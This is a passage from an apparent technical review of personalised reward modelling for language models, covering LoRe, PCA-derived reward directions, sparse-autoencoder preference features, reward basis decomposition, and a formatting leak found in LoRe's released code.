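The central model gives each person one set of weights for all subjects. Somebody who wants blunt advice about a bakery should, according to the model, also want bluntness after a bereavement. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, study a design that drops this assumption. It has K linear reward heads, or experts, on a frozen reward model, and a small network called a router that mixes them:

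r(x, y) = Σ_k π_k(x) r_k(x, y)

The router's weights π_k(x) are non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe, but they depend on the prompt instead of the person. The training data do not need to include annotator identities.

With ordinary training, the router mixed the experts almost evenly and the experts behaved much alike. Wang and colleagues added penalties that make the router concentrate on a few experts per prompt, use all of them across the data, and keep their judgments uncorrelated. They trained five experts on a collection of human preferences covering academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions, without giving the model the subject labels. With the penalties, 84.8% of the prompts that each expert handled most belonged to a single subject, compared with 60.8% without them. The penalties also lowered accuracy on preferences from 72.9% to 70.2%.

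Personalising the model means updating only the router. With 50 examples, this raised accuracy on the RPR benchmark by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the same design without the penalties, which suggests that sparse, distinct experts are easier to recombine.

They also offer a way around the identifiability problem, because the penalties favour some bases over others. But the experts in the first test correspond to subjects, and an expert on cooking questions does not represent a disagreement among cooks. The penalty on correlation may even discourage axes on which people disagree. It squares the correlation, so it penalises two experts with exactly opposite judgments as heavily as two identical ones. Yet a model with non-negative weights needs opposing experts to represent people with opposing preferences.

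*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds a stable description of each person by matching their past choices to entries in a shared list of learned vectors. A further network then combines the selected entries with the current request. One person's modeled preferences can therefore vary by subject, but the design replaces continuous weights with a limited set of types.

### When annotators' choices reveal the axes

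Some studies report gains from personal weights, while others find that pooled models do as well. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to establish when personalisation should succeed. In the paper's setup, an assistant repeatedly answers requests from a fixed, finite group of people, records which responses they choose, and refits the shared axes and each person's weights. Kang measures regret, the reward lost when the response the fitted model ranks first for a person is not their true favourite.

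The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to more than two responses, and that some setting of the model describes their rewards exactly. It also assumes that the possible settings form a closed, bounded set and that rewards vary continuously with them. For each person and request, the best response must beat the second-best by at least a fixed margin, which rules out the near-ties common in real preference data. The assistant must also keep sampling from the range of responses the original language model would give.

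The diversity condition says that any error in the shared axes that matters for recommendations must also be detectable in somebody's choices. Let g be the change in a response's K scores when a wrong set of axes replaces the true one, and let G be the average of w_u w_uᵀ over the group. The average squared effect on people's rewards is then the average of gᵀGg over responses. Kang requires this average to stay above some positive level for every wrong set of axes that would cause bad recommendations while leaving everyone's weights almost unchanged.

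The condition is met if people's weight vectors span all K dimensions, which makes G invertible. The vectors of Ines, Jonas and Karim span both bluntness and length. Two people with weights of +2 and −2 on bluntness and zero on length disagree strongly, but their vectors are opposite and span only one dimension, so disagreement does not guarantee diversity in Kang's sense.

If the diversity condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long the assistant runs, even if it never experiments deliberately. Without it, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever learning method the developer uses within the permitted sampling range. Kang therefore calls diversity both sufficient and necessary for bounded regret.

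The second half of the theorem is vacuous, because the diversity condition cannot fail while the other assumptions hold. A lemma in Kang's appendix proves from those other assumptions alone that every set of axes and weights that leads to bad recommendations also predicts choices measurably worse. Another theorem in the appendix proves that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition. Intuitively, if nobody in the group cares about length, an error in the length axis changes nobody's favourite response.

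Kang's simulations agree with the first half. With ten simulated people and ten axes, total regret in one run reached 37,805 by round 200,000 and had not grown by round 400,000. In two other runs, it grew by less than 1% between those rounds. But by round 200,000, each person had answered about 20,000 questions, roughly 300 times the median in Community Alignment.

The theorem does not cover newcomers. If none of the original annotators cared about length, nothing in their data would have led training to include a length direction in V. A newcomer who does care about length will then get a poor reward model however many questions they answer, as with Freedman's fixed basis. Inspecting the original annotators' weights would not reveal the missing direction, since none of their choices depended on length.

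## Finding axes in the differences between responses

LoRe and similar methods require data on who made each choice, which few preference datasets record, and the axes they return have no names. But every preference dataset contains pairs of responses, and subtracting one response's vector from the other's shows how the two differ. Annotators can express preferences only about such differences, so the main directions in which responses differ are natural candidates for contested axes.

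### Principal components of preference data

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, turn such differences into reward directions without training a new model. They take 550,000 preference pairs, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and run the responses through a frozen reward model or language model. For each pair they compute

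z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)

where φ is a response's hidden state. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions at right angles to each other and ranks them by how much the z vectors vary along them. Every component w serves as a reward model of its own, with r = w·φ. Hidden states with 2,048 entries yield 2,048 of these Decomposed Reward Models, and the researchers use the first 100.

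It isn't obvious why directions of variation should be directions of preference, and Luo and colleagues offer a derivation. Bradley–Terry training with a penalty on large weights maximises

J(w) = E[log σ(w·z)] − λ‖w‖²

where E is the average over pairs. At the maximum the gradient is zero:

E[(1 − σ(w·z)) z] − 2λw = 0

When w·z is small, 1 − σ(w·z) is approximately ½ + c(w·z) for some constant c. The researchers also assume that the z vectors average zero, which they can ensure by subtracting the mean. The ½ then drops out, leaving

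Σw = (2λ/c) w

where Σ is the covariance matrix of z. Principal components are the vectors that satisfy an equation of this form.

Luo and colleagues call the connection approximate, but it has a more basic fault. The constant c is −¼, so the equation requires Σ to have the eigenvalue −8λ, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The only solution is w = 0. This makes sense, because data with the mean removed favour no direction on average. If we keep the mean, the same approximation gives

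w = 2 (E[zzᵀ] + 8λI)⁻¹ m, where m = E[z]

and the learned direction depends on m, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Among components with the same average difference, this formula gives the least weight to those with the most variation, which PCA ranks first.

### What the labels contribute

Suppose the annotator in one of the pairs had chosen the other response. The vector z would become −z. But PCA works with zzᵀ, the table of products of z's entries, and (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses therefore changes nothing in this table. The labels enter the covariance matrix only through the mean that PCA subtracts:

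Σ = E[zzᵀ] − mmᵀ

Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by exactly one unit of bluntness. The table shows how much variation PCA would find along the bluntness axis.

| Annotators | Blunter response wins | Mean of z | Variance of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always chooses the blunter response | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% at +2, 40% at −2 | 57.6% | 0.152 | 0.977 |
| 50% at +2, 50% at −2 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
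| Everyone guesses | 50% | 0 | 1 |

An even split between annotators with firm, opposing preferences gives the same result as complete indifference. A unanimous preference would disappear from the components, although some variation would remain because real differences vary in size. The components mainly describe how the responses in a dataset vary, and the labels only remove some of the variation along the direction that annotators favour on average.

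That average direction carries information. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) plots a small Qwen model's hidden states and shows that chosen and rejected responses mostly overlap but have distinct centres. Shuffling the labels made the centres merge. The vector between the two centres is m, which PCA subtracts.

Labels can also affect the components indirectly. Luo and colleagues took hidden states mainly from reward models, and earlier preference training had already shaped those states. This may be why the first component alone does about as well as a newly trained reward head. Swapping the two responses in a random half of the pairs before running PCA would test the label-swap argument directly. If the argument is right, the components should hardly change.

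### How well the components predict

To adapt to a new user, Luo and colleagues compute each component's average loss L on a few of the user's choices and set its weight to

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

The weights are positive and sum to one, as in LoRe, so a user who dislikes what a component rewards needs the reversed component −w. PCA leaves the sign of a component arbitrary, and the researchers say both versions should be considered. The formula also separates good components from useless ones only weakly. A component that predicts every choice correctly and with certainty has a loss of 0, and it gets only twice the weight of one that scores all responses equally, which has a loss of ln 2. Components that are confidently wrong get much less weight.

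The "new users" in the experiments are attributes from benchmarks. One in the RPR benchmark, for instance, always prefers the more humorous response. The table gives percentage accuracy on five RPR attributes, using hidden states from a reward model based on Gemma-2B. The last two columns use 100 directions, weighted using five labelled pairs.

| Attribute | Single trained head | Best of 100 components | Random directions, weighted | Components, weighted |
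|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6 | 79.8 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 66.2 | 82.5 | 78.2 | 87.1 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7 | 88.5 | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1 | 88.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Humour and entertainment | 69.0 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 97.5 |

The "best of 100" figures are biased upward because the researchers chose the component for each attribute by its score on the test itself, while the trained head had one attempt. On 85 test pairs, the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score about 64%. Luck can't explain the 96.4% for humour, but it may explain some of the smaller gains. No single component does well on all five attributes. The best one scores 73.5% across them, compared with 71.4% for the trained head.

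The weighted versions are a fairer test and reach 90.0% overall. However, weighted random directions reach 84.8%, achieving 72% of the improvement over the trained head. With a larger Llama-based reward model, the better of two kinds of random direction achieves 36% of the improvement. Much of the gain therefore comes from having many directions and a few labelled examples of the attribute. The rest favours PCA, which is compatible with the label-swap argument, since directions along which responses vary a lot are more likely than random ones to reflect systematic properties such as humour.

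These results are good evidence that a linear combination of components can pick out humour or storytelling, but not that people differ about either, because the method never compares one annotator with another. The components also don't match the attributes one to one, since component 9 is the best for both user-friendliness and humour, and component 12 for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues did not inspect each component to find out what it stands for.

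### Learning the features before using the labels

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences, which depend only on the prompts and responses, from expressed preferences, which also depend on the labels. A measurable preference is a feature that varies between the responses in a dataset's pairs, so that annotators' choices could reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response annotators choose. A developer can therefore list the measurable preferences before paying for any labels.

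Movva and colleagues find both kinds in three steps. They randomly choose which response in each pair is A, convert both responses to vectors of 1,536 numbers with an embedding model, and subtract B's vector from A's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, without using the labels, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. They also drop the usual ReLU step, so a feature for emojis can be positive when A has more of them and negative when B does. With ReLU, the autoencoder tended to learn a separate feature for each case.

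To name each feature, the researchers have a GPT-5 model read five pairs with large values of that feature and describe what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model then judges, for 300 other pairs, which response fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature if these judgments correlate significantly with its values. A correlation of about 0.18 passes, so some names fit only loosely. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When the researchers used the top 32 principal components instead, only 4.9 passed on average, so most components probably combine properties in ways that no short phrase describes.

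Finally, they use the labels. For each feature they fit

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βf + γℓ)

where f is the feature's value, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The slope β measures how strongly the feature predicts choices among responses of similar length. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing the request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and Movva and colleagues later use this feature to correct unsafe labels.

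One feature from Community Alignment closely resembles the hedging in the bakery example. It marks answers that depend on the user's preferences and circumstances instead of giving a definite recommendation. It changes the win rate by only one point, perhaps because annotators don't care about it or because they are split. In other datasets, Reddit users favour definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points, while PRISM's annotators mark down definitive opinions by 8 points. But these groups read different answers to different questions, so the contrast doesn't show that they would disagree about the same pair.

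A named feature isn't necessarily the reason for a choice. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. A reward model could still learn to penalise any emphasis on sustainability, even where it is relevant.

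### How much of the choice the features explain

The researchers measure prediction by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which A won than to a random pair in which A lost, so guessing yields 0.5. A regression on all the features scores 0.672 on average over five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model they fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. The features achieve 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The features omit anything that depends on how a response fits its prompt, because the vectors represent the responses alone.

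Community Alignment's annotators wrote explanations for some of their choices, which the autoencoder did not use. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the response pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The gap suggests that the features capture differences people notice, although many features are so broad that a third of explanations match by chance.

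The researchers chose to use 32 features, so that number isn't an estimate of how many things people care about. With 128 features, they found 72 distinct, nameable ones in Community Alignment, compared with 24 at the default setting, but predictions did not improve.

### Measuring how contested a feature is

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues can give every annotator a personal slope:

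P(annotator a prefers A) = σ(α + βₐf + γℓ), βₐ ~ N(β, τ²)

The slopes follow a normal distribution with mean β, the typical preference, and standard deviation τ, the spread between people. The researchers fit a separate regression for each annotator and then estimate τ from the variation among the slopes, after allowing for the chance variation expected from limited data. τ therefore directly measures how contested an axis is. The table gives the five features with the largest τ and one of those with the smallest. The last column is the share of annotators whose slope would have the opposite sign to β under the normal distribution.

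| Feature | Mean slope β | Spread τ | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafted text in prose, without an outline or formal template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
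| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Annotators disagree far more about paragraphs versus lists than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators go against the majority and prefer paragraphs (rounding can explain the difference from 19%). For an annotator whose slope is one τ below the mean, at −0.79, an increase of one standard deviation in "prose" cuts a response's chance of winning from 50% to 31%. For an annotator one τ above the mean, with a slope of 0.05, the same increase has almost no effect.

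The spread of the slopes and the share with the opposite sign measure different things. Almost everyone prefers practical suggestions to systemic critique, but some much more strongly than others. Food has the largest share of opposite signs only because all its slopes are close to zero, so annotators disagree little about it.

Differences in care can also increase τ, because a careless annotator's slope is closer to zero than a careful annotator's, even if they have the same taste. Slopes with opposite signs are stronger evidence that preferences differ, provided that enough choices support them, because carelessness can't turn a liking for lists into a liking for paragraphs. Slopes may also vary because annotators wrote some of their own prompts. A person who mostly asks for itineraries may choose lists for that reason alone.

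When Movva and colleagues randomly split the annotators in half, the two halves' rankings of 31 features by τ had a correlation of 0.77, so τ is fairly reproducible within this population. Preferences about lists varied significantly with age, education and gender, and preferences about sustainability varied with country and political affiliation.

The 18% depends on the assumption of a normal distribution and on who took part. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tests a similar question with about 20,000 people's judgments of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. One model lets people differ only in how strongly they weight shared axes, and another also lets them reverse an axis. Allowing reversal added almost nothing to the accuracy of predictions for faces. For artworks, it raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.021, on top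 of 0.123 from differences in strength. The artwork raters were spread continuously along an axis from abstract to figurative, with 28% on the opposite side from the population. This supports treating raters as a single distribution rather than two separate camps. But the share on the opposite side was much smaller when a different group rated the same artworks, so the 18% may not carry over to other annotators.

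### Personalising one feature

Movva and colleagues next tested whether knowing an annotator's position on the most contested feature improves predictions. They fitted a common model to annotators who had made few choices. For each annotator who had made more, they adjusted only the slope for paragraphs against lists, using between one and 16 of that person's conversations, and then predicted the choices in the rest. The normal distribution with spread τ kept the adjustment small when there was little data for a person, as in partial pooling.

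AUC rose by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations. With only a few conversations, the gain was larger when the researchers selected pairs that differed strongly in format than when they sampled at random. A small gain is expected because only four of 32 features are active per pair, so the average feature is inactive in seven of eight pairs, and because most annotators share the majority's preference for lists. The test shows that the difference between people persists across conversations. The researchers expect black-box personalisation to predict better, but it would not let a developer adapt format without changing political content. They could not test many features at once because each annotator had made too few choices.

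All these features come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a separate model that turns texts into vectors. The study does not examine the hidden states of the assistant that a developer wants to train. When the researchers repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with another embedding model, they found features with similar descriptions, so the features are probably real properties of the texts.

### Axes that start from reasons

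A researcher can begin with reasons for choosing one option over another and look for a direction that matches each reason, instead of finding directions first and then naming them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ask a language model to write reasons for choosing each option in a sample of pairs. The model condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named axes, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas. It then judges which of two options scores higher on each axis, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these judgments into a score for every option on that axis. A linear probe fitted to the scores finds a direction for each axis, again in the space of a separate text-embedding model.

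Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the axes on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. Personal reward models, which had only these choices to learn from, predicted left-out choices better when restricted to the ten named axes than when restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Ten principal components did about as well as the named axes. Those components came from the options alone, so their success also supports the label-swap argument that PCA can provide a useful space for modelling people without learning anything from preferences.

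The evidence is weaker for assistants' answers. The method produced 15 axes for them, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but the researchers did not test these on people. Together, the axes account for 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 14–17% in the other domains. People may still care about properties that account for little variation, but only data on their choices could show whether they do.

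Participants did not write their reasons, but some could correct the model's guesses. After each choice, these participants saw what it implied on three axes and could either confirm or remove each statement or change its strength. Confirming and removing improved accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no significant difference for films (−0.7 points). Participants still preferred the resulting descriptions of their taste in films to the uncorrected ones, so a person's approval of a named axis is weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

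*DesignPref* (2025) collected 1,378 explanations from thirteen designers for their earlier choices on 106 pairs of visual designs that had split the group 55/45 or closer. The explanations fell into six themes, with clean layout and readability the most common, followed by obvious buttons and controls. Most designers want readability, so two who chose opposite designs may both have wanted it and disagreed about which design had more. A common reason for people's choices may therefore not be an axis on which their preferences differ, even on pairs that divide them almost evenly.

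Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, applied the approach to real choices between chatbots' answers. They showed GPT-4o 18,319 choices and asked for likely reasons behind each one. After merging similar phrases, they kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data. The most common were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). When 50 people were given a list of possible reasons for a choice, they selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. But they were explaining other people's choices, so the check shows only that the reasons are plausible.

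Vodrahalli and colleagues write that the 21 categories capture over 89% of preference variation across individuals. That figure is the share of GPT-4o's 4,469 distinct phrases that fall into those categories. They did not compare one person's choices with another's, so it doesn't measure how many axes separate people. They also hid the sign of each preference by instructing GPT-4o to phrase every reason as wanting more of something. A user who dislikes short answers appears under "thoroughness", and one who dislikes long answers appears under "concise", which accounts for another 15% of choices. Those two categories may be opposite ends of one contested axis, or the same users may want long answers to some questions and short answers to others.

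## Testing for personal directions in real preference data

Movva and colleagues adjusted one named feature for each annotator. LoRe and similar methods could capture more, since they fit a whole personal direction to each annotator's choices. One way to test whether they do is to fit the directions, remove whatever is personal in them, and see whether the predictions get worse. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Community Alignment and PRISM in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. The result is directly relevant to the jury proposal of Freedman, a co-author of the paper, because it models jurors with LoRe or a similar method.

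### Separating the shared part from the personal part

Reward basis decomposition (RBD) keeps LoRe's formula, in which annotator u's direction is V w_u, but splits the weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All annotators share the weights w̄, and δ_u is annotator u's deviation from them. The population direction is V w̄. Unlike LoRe's weights, these weights can be negative.

In the original bakery split, bluntness is the only axis, with a weight of +2 for 60% of people and −2 for the other 40%. The average weight w̄ is 0.4, so δ_u is +1.6 for the first group and −2.4 for the second. The full model predicts 88.1% of choices correctly. With every δ_u set to zero, the model predicts the blunt answer for everyone and is correct 57.6% of the time, so the personal terms add 30.5 percentage points of accuracy.

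The choices alone do not determine the split, because adding a vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves all predictions unchanged. Two penalties, added to the average Bradley–Terry loss, settle it:

λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ (1/N) Σ_u ‖V δ_u‖²

N is the number of annotators. A large λ_δ penalizes personal departures heavily, so the model uses them only for choices that the shared part explains badly. The researchers picked the penalty strengths that worked best on validation data, 0.01 for λ_pop and 10 for λ_δ. Ten was the largest value in their initial search, but validation accuracy hardly varied across the values they tried.

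### No measurable gain from the personal terms

Eldagla and colleagues selected 200 annotators from Community Alignment, each with at least 50 English preference pairs. They used frozen hidden states from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, and compared RBD with that model's own scores. They kept all pairs from the same conversation turn together so that no response could appear in both the training and test data.

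The base reward model predicted 64.0% of the test choices correctly, and RBD improved on this by 3.0 ± 0.4 percentage points. All of this improvement came from the population direction. The personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 points across different numbers of shared directions and five random starts.

The penalty on personal terms doesn't seem to explain the lack of gain, since the researchers varied λ_δ from 0 to 16 and found no gain at any setting. The test at λ_δ = 0 is less conclusive than it looks, because training stops once validation performance levels off. The personal terms may have had little time to grow by then, since only one person's choices move each δ_u, while every annotator's choices move w̄. The researchers also found no gain when they looked separately at the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250.

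They then fitted the model to 140 annotators, froze V and w̄, and estimated a δ_u for each of the other 60 from a few of that person's pairs. The base reward model scored 63.8% on these 60 annotators.

| Pairs from each new person | Population direction only | With a personal term | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
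| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The population direction worked about as well for newcomers as for the original annotators, and adding a personal term never helped.

PRISM gave the same result. The population direction scored 63.3%, compared with 59.0% for the base reward model, but an annotator's own direction predicted their choices no better than the direction of another annotator chosen at random. PRISM is weak evidence on its own because it has few pairs per person.

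Removing the personal terms after training doesn't show whether they helped during training. They could absorb unusual choices that would otherwise distort w̄. On one split of Community Alignment, the population direction scored 70.5%, while a single direction fitted by ordinary logistic regression scored 64.9%. The personal terms could explain this gap, but the two fits may also differ in how strongly they limit overfitting. Retraining RBD with every δ_u fixed at zero and the other settings unchanged would isolate the effect of the personal terms.

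### Checking that the method can find personal directions

A method that never finds personal directions would produce the same null result, so the researchers tested RBD on data where they had planted some. They created 60 simulated annotators, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. A language model wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, covering a high and a low version of every concept. All the annotators judged the same responses, because if each had judged responses written for them alone, one shared direction could have identified those responses without capturing any individual tastes.

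On one split of this data, a single direction for everyone predicted 52.2% of choices correctly, and each annotator's own direction predicted 91.1%. Over four random seeds, an annotator's own direction beat another annotator's by 40 points on average. In the two real datasets, this advantage was about zero.

However, the planted differences were easier to find than real ones are likely to be. The simulated annotators never contradicted themselves, and the researchers discarded pairs where an annotator had almost no preference. RBD also reached 89.0% with only one shared direction, which each annotator could follow or reverse. That direction therefore explained most of the choices, although the researchers had built the annotators from ten concepts. RBD was much worse at telling individuals apart, matching about half of them to somebody else's planted direction.

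In another control, the researchers used PRISM's real hidden states. They chose a direction, removed each response pair's existing difference along it, and inserted a new one. Half of the simulated annotators preferred responses further along the direction, and the other half preferred the reverse. With 15 pairs per annotator, accuracy rose from 54% with nothing inserted to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough data to detect a preference this strong.

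But even the weakest preference they inserted was very strong, at half the length of a typical difference between two responses. If real differences were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, their typical size along any one direction would be 1/64 of their length, which is 32 times smaller than the inserted preference. Real differences are not spread evenly, so the true ratio will vary by direction. The researchers tested nothing between zero and this strength, so we can't tell how weak a preference must be for RBD to miss it. They acknowledge that the controls don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the hidden states encode differently.

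### The formatting error behind LoRe's high accuracy

The null result conflicts with the large gains that Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released with the LoRe paper, they found that it stored each chosen response as a string but each rejected response as a list. The step that prepares text for the language model then included the list's square brackets, quotation marks and commas in the input. If an annotator had preferred response B in the bakery example, the model would have received B as ordinary prose and A wrapped in brackets and quotation marks.

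A reward model could therefore identify the chosen response from its punctuation without learning anything about preferences. The held-out data had the same flaw, so testing on it did not expose the problem. Held-out accuracy was about 98% with this code, but fell to about 59%, no better than the base reward model, after the researchers formatted both responses identically. The error had also made all the shared directions converge on the one that detected the punctuation, and they stopped converging after the correction.

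They also fixed two smaller problems. The code had embedded 151 empty rejected responses as a pair of square brackets, so they discarded those responses. The code was also meant to keep the shared directions close to the base model's reward direction, but it had loaded a column from an unrelated internal layer instead of the reward direction.

The error's effect on the published results is less clear. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% for LoRe on PRISM, not 98%, and 61.0% for a pooled model on new people. The punctuation difference lies along a single direction, so a pooled model could have used it just as well and should also have scored close to 98%. Eldagla and colleagues say the LoRe team privately attributed the discrepancy to the preprocessing error, but do not explain how the error would have favoured LoRe over the pooled model by ten points. LoRe's lead is not good evidence for personal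 directions until somebody reproduces it on corrected data.

On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the base reward model. It predicted 99.5% of training choices but only 61% of test choices, so it had largely memorised the training data. This comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRe because the researchers turned off its penalty for moving away from the base reward direction. They called that the most favourable setting, although the base direction scored higher than LoRe. The result for RBD's personal terms doesn't depend on this comparison.

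Simple checks could have caught the error. The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were so inconsistent that even a perfect model of their leanings would be right only about 80% of the time, so an accuracy of 98% should prompt a search for a leak. Running a pooled model on the same prepared data would also help, because personalisation cannot explain a pooled model's score of 98%.

Another check is to swap the chosen and rejected labels at random, retrain, and see whether accuracy falls to 50%. The swap has to happen in the raw data, before formatting, because the code would then still put brackets around whichever response was labeled "rejected", and accuracy would stay high enough to reveal the error. If the labels were swapped after computing the hidden states, the brackets would no longer match them, so accuracy would fall to 50% and the error would go unnoticed.

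### Evidence that real people differ

Movva and colleagues found a lasting personal difference in Community Alignment, where RBD found none. When they adjusted for how strongly each annotator prefers lists to paragraphs, they predicted that person's other choices slightly better.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) represents people in words. The method uses a language model to guess why a user preferred one response to another, and keeps the explanations that lead to correct predictions. The model then writes a short description of the user, called a persona, and selects some of the user's past choices as examples. Another language model receives the persona and examples and judges which of two new responses the user would prefer.

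They tested this on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, and 723 participants in PRISM. They kept prompts where tastes seemed likely to differ and response pairs on which five automated judges disagreed. The table gives percentage accuracy for methods built on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| The same judge with persona and examples | 61.6 | 55.2 |
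| VPL | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3 | 64.3 |
| Pooled reward model with persona and examples | 69.7 | 62.7 |

The persona and examples helped the judge. With a larger Llama model, the best version of the method beat the strongest alternative for judges by 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. But this improvement may not come from knowing the individual, because examples of what one Chatbot Arena user likes also show what such users like in general. The main comparison can't separate these two effects because no judge in it received another person's examples. RBD separates them by comparing an annotator's own direction with somebody else's.

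The personas do contain some information about individuals. PRISM's participants had stated what they most wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona matched the statement of the participant it described. For personas written by the largest model, it found a match in 56.1% of cases, compared with about 46–47% when the statement came from a random participant.

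The pooled reward model beat VPL and PAL by 6 to 13 points, partly because it was trained on the full datasets while the personal models used only the filtered part. A fairer test adds personas to the pooled model. This improved accuracy slightly in three of six combinations of model and dataset, but the differences fell within the confidence intervals. Personal information therefore helped a judge with little information about the population, but added little or nothing to a model that had learned the population's preferences. RBD shows the same pattern.

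Other work has met similar difficulties. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) concludes that user profiles carry a useful signal but that models have difficulty using it reliably. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found that, on a task about writing product reviews, a reward model trained on one user's data was worse at selecting responses for that user than a model trained on everyone's.

### Why RBD may have missed these differences

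**Too few choices per person** is the simplest explanation. The median annotator in Community Alignment has 225 pairs, but these come from only about 75 choices. The researchers set some aside for validation and testing, which left about 45 choices for training. If data is the problem, personal terms should start to help as the same people make more choices. Personal terms gave no gain for the 37 annotators with the most pairs, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation because those annotators had just slightly more data than the median.

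RBD also has a harder task than Movva and colleagues did. They already knew which feature to adjust and estimated one number per person, whereas RBD with eight shared directions estimates eight per person and must also learn the directions. Its penalty may make the directions harder to learn. An annotator's choices shape the shared directions in proportion to that annotator's weights, so if the personal terms stay close to zero, training does little to bring a contested axis into V.

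Researchers could test this by finding the direction in Skywork's hidden states that separates paragraphs from lists, fixing it as a column of V, and fitting one personal weight along it. If predictions improve for the same 200 annotators, the difference can be read from the hidden states and the free fit missed it. If predictions don't improve, the choice of hidden states becomes a more likely explanation. Skywork had already been trained to give each response one score for everybody, which may have weakened distinctions that matter only to some people. Repeating the test with the text embeddings that Movva and colleagues used would show whether the hidden states are the problem.

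The effects may also be too weak to change many predictions. Under the normal distribution that Movva and colleagues fitted, about 19% of annotators lean towards paragraphs over lists. Suppose one pair of responses in eight differs in this respect, as for an average feature, and nothing else affects the choice in those pairs. Even a model that knew everyone's exact slope would then predict only about 0.7 percentage points more choices correctly than one that assumed everyone prefers lists. The achievable gain is smaller, because other features affect real choices and a model has to estimate the slopes. It could easily be close to the 0.19-point variation in RBD's result.

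Accuracy also doesn't reflect how strong a preference is, because it depends only on which response scores higher. If two people both like lists but one cares much more, the model predicts the same winner for both whenever the responses differ only in format. *PEBS* (2026) addresses a related difference by fitting a separate calibration for each PRISM annotator. Measuring how well RBD predicts the probability of each choice, as well as the winner, would show whether its personal terms capture these differences in strength.

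For PRISM, the cause may be the responses, since Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed that these vary too little to reveal some differences in values. This explanation fits Community Alignment less well, because its responses vary more in this respect.

Finally, most people in these datasets may want much the same things from an assistant, apart from a few matters such as format. Having annotators judge the same responses more than once would help test this. If they agree with themselves much more often than with each other, the null result reflects a limit of the method or the hidden states.

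### Why the fitted directions are hard to name

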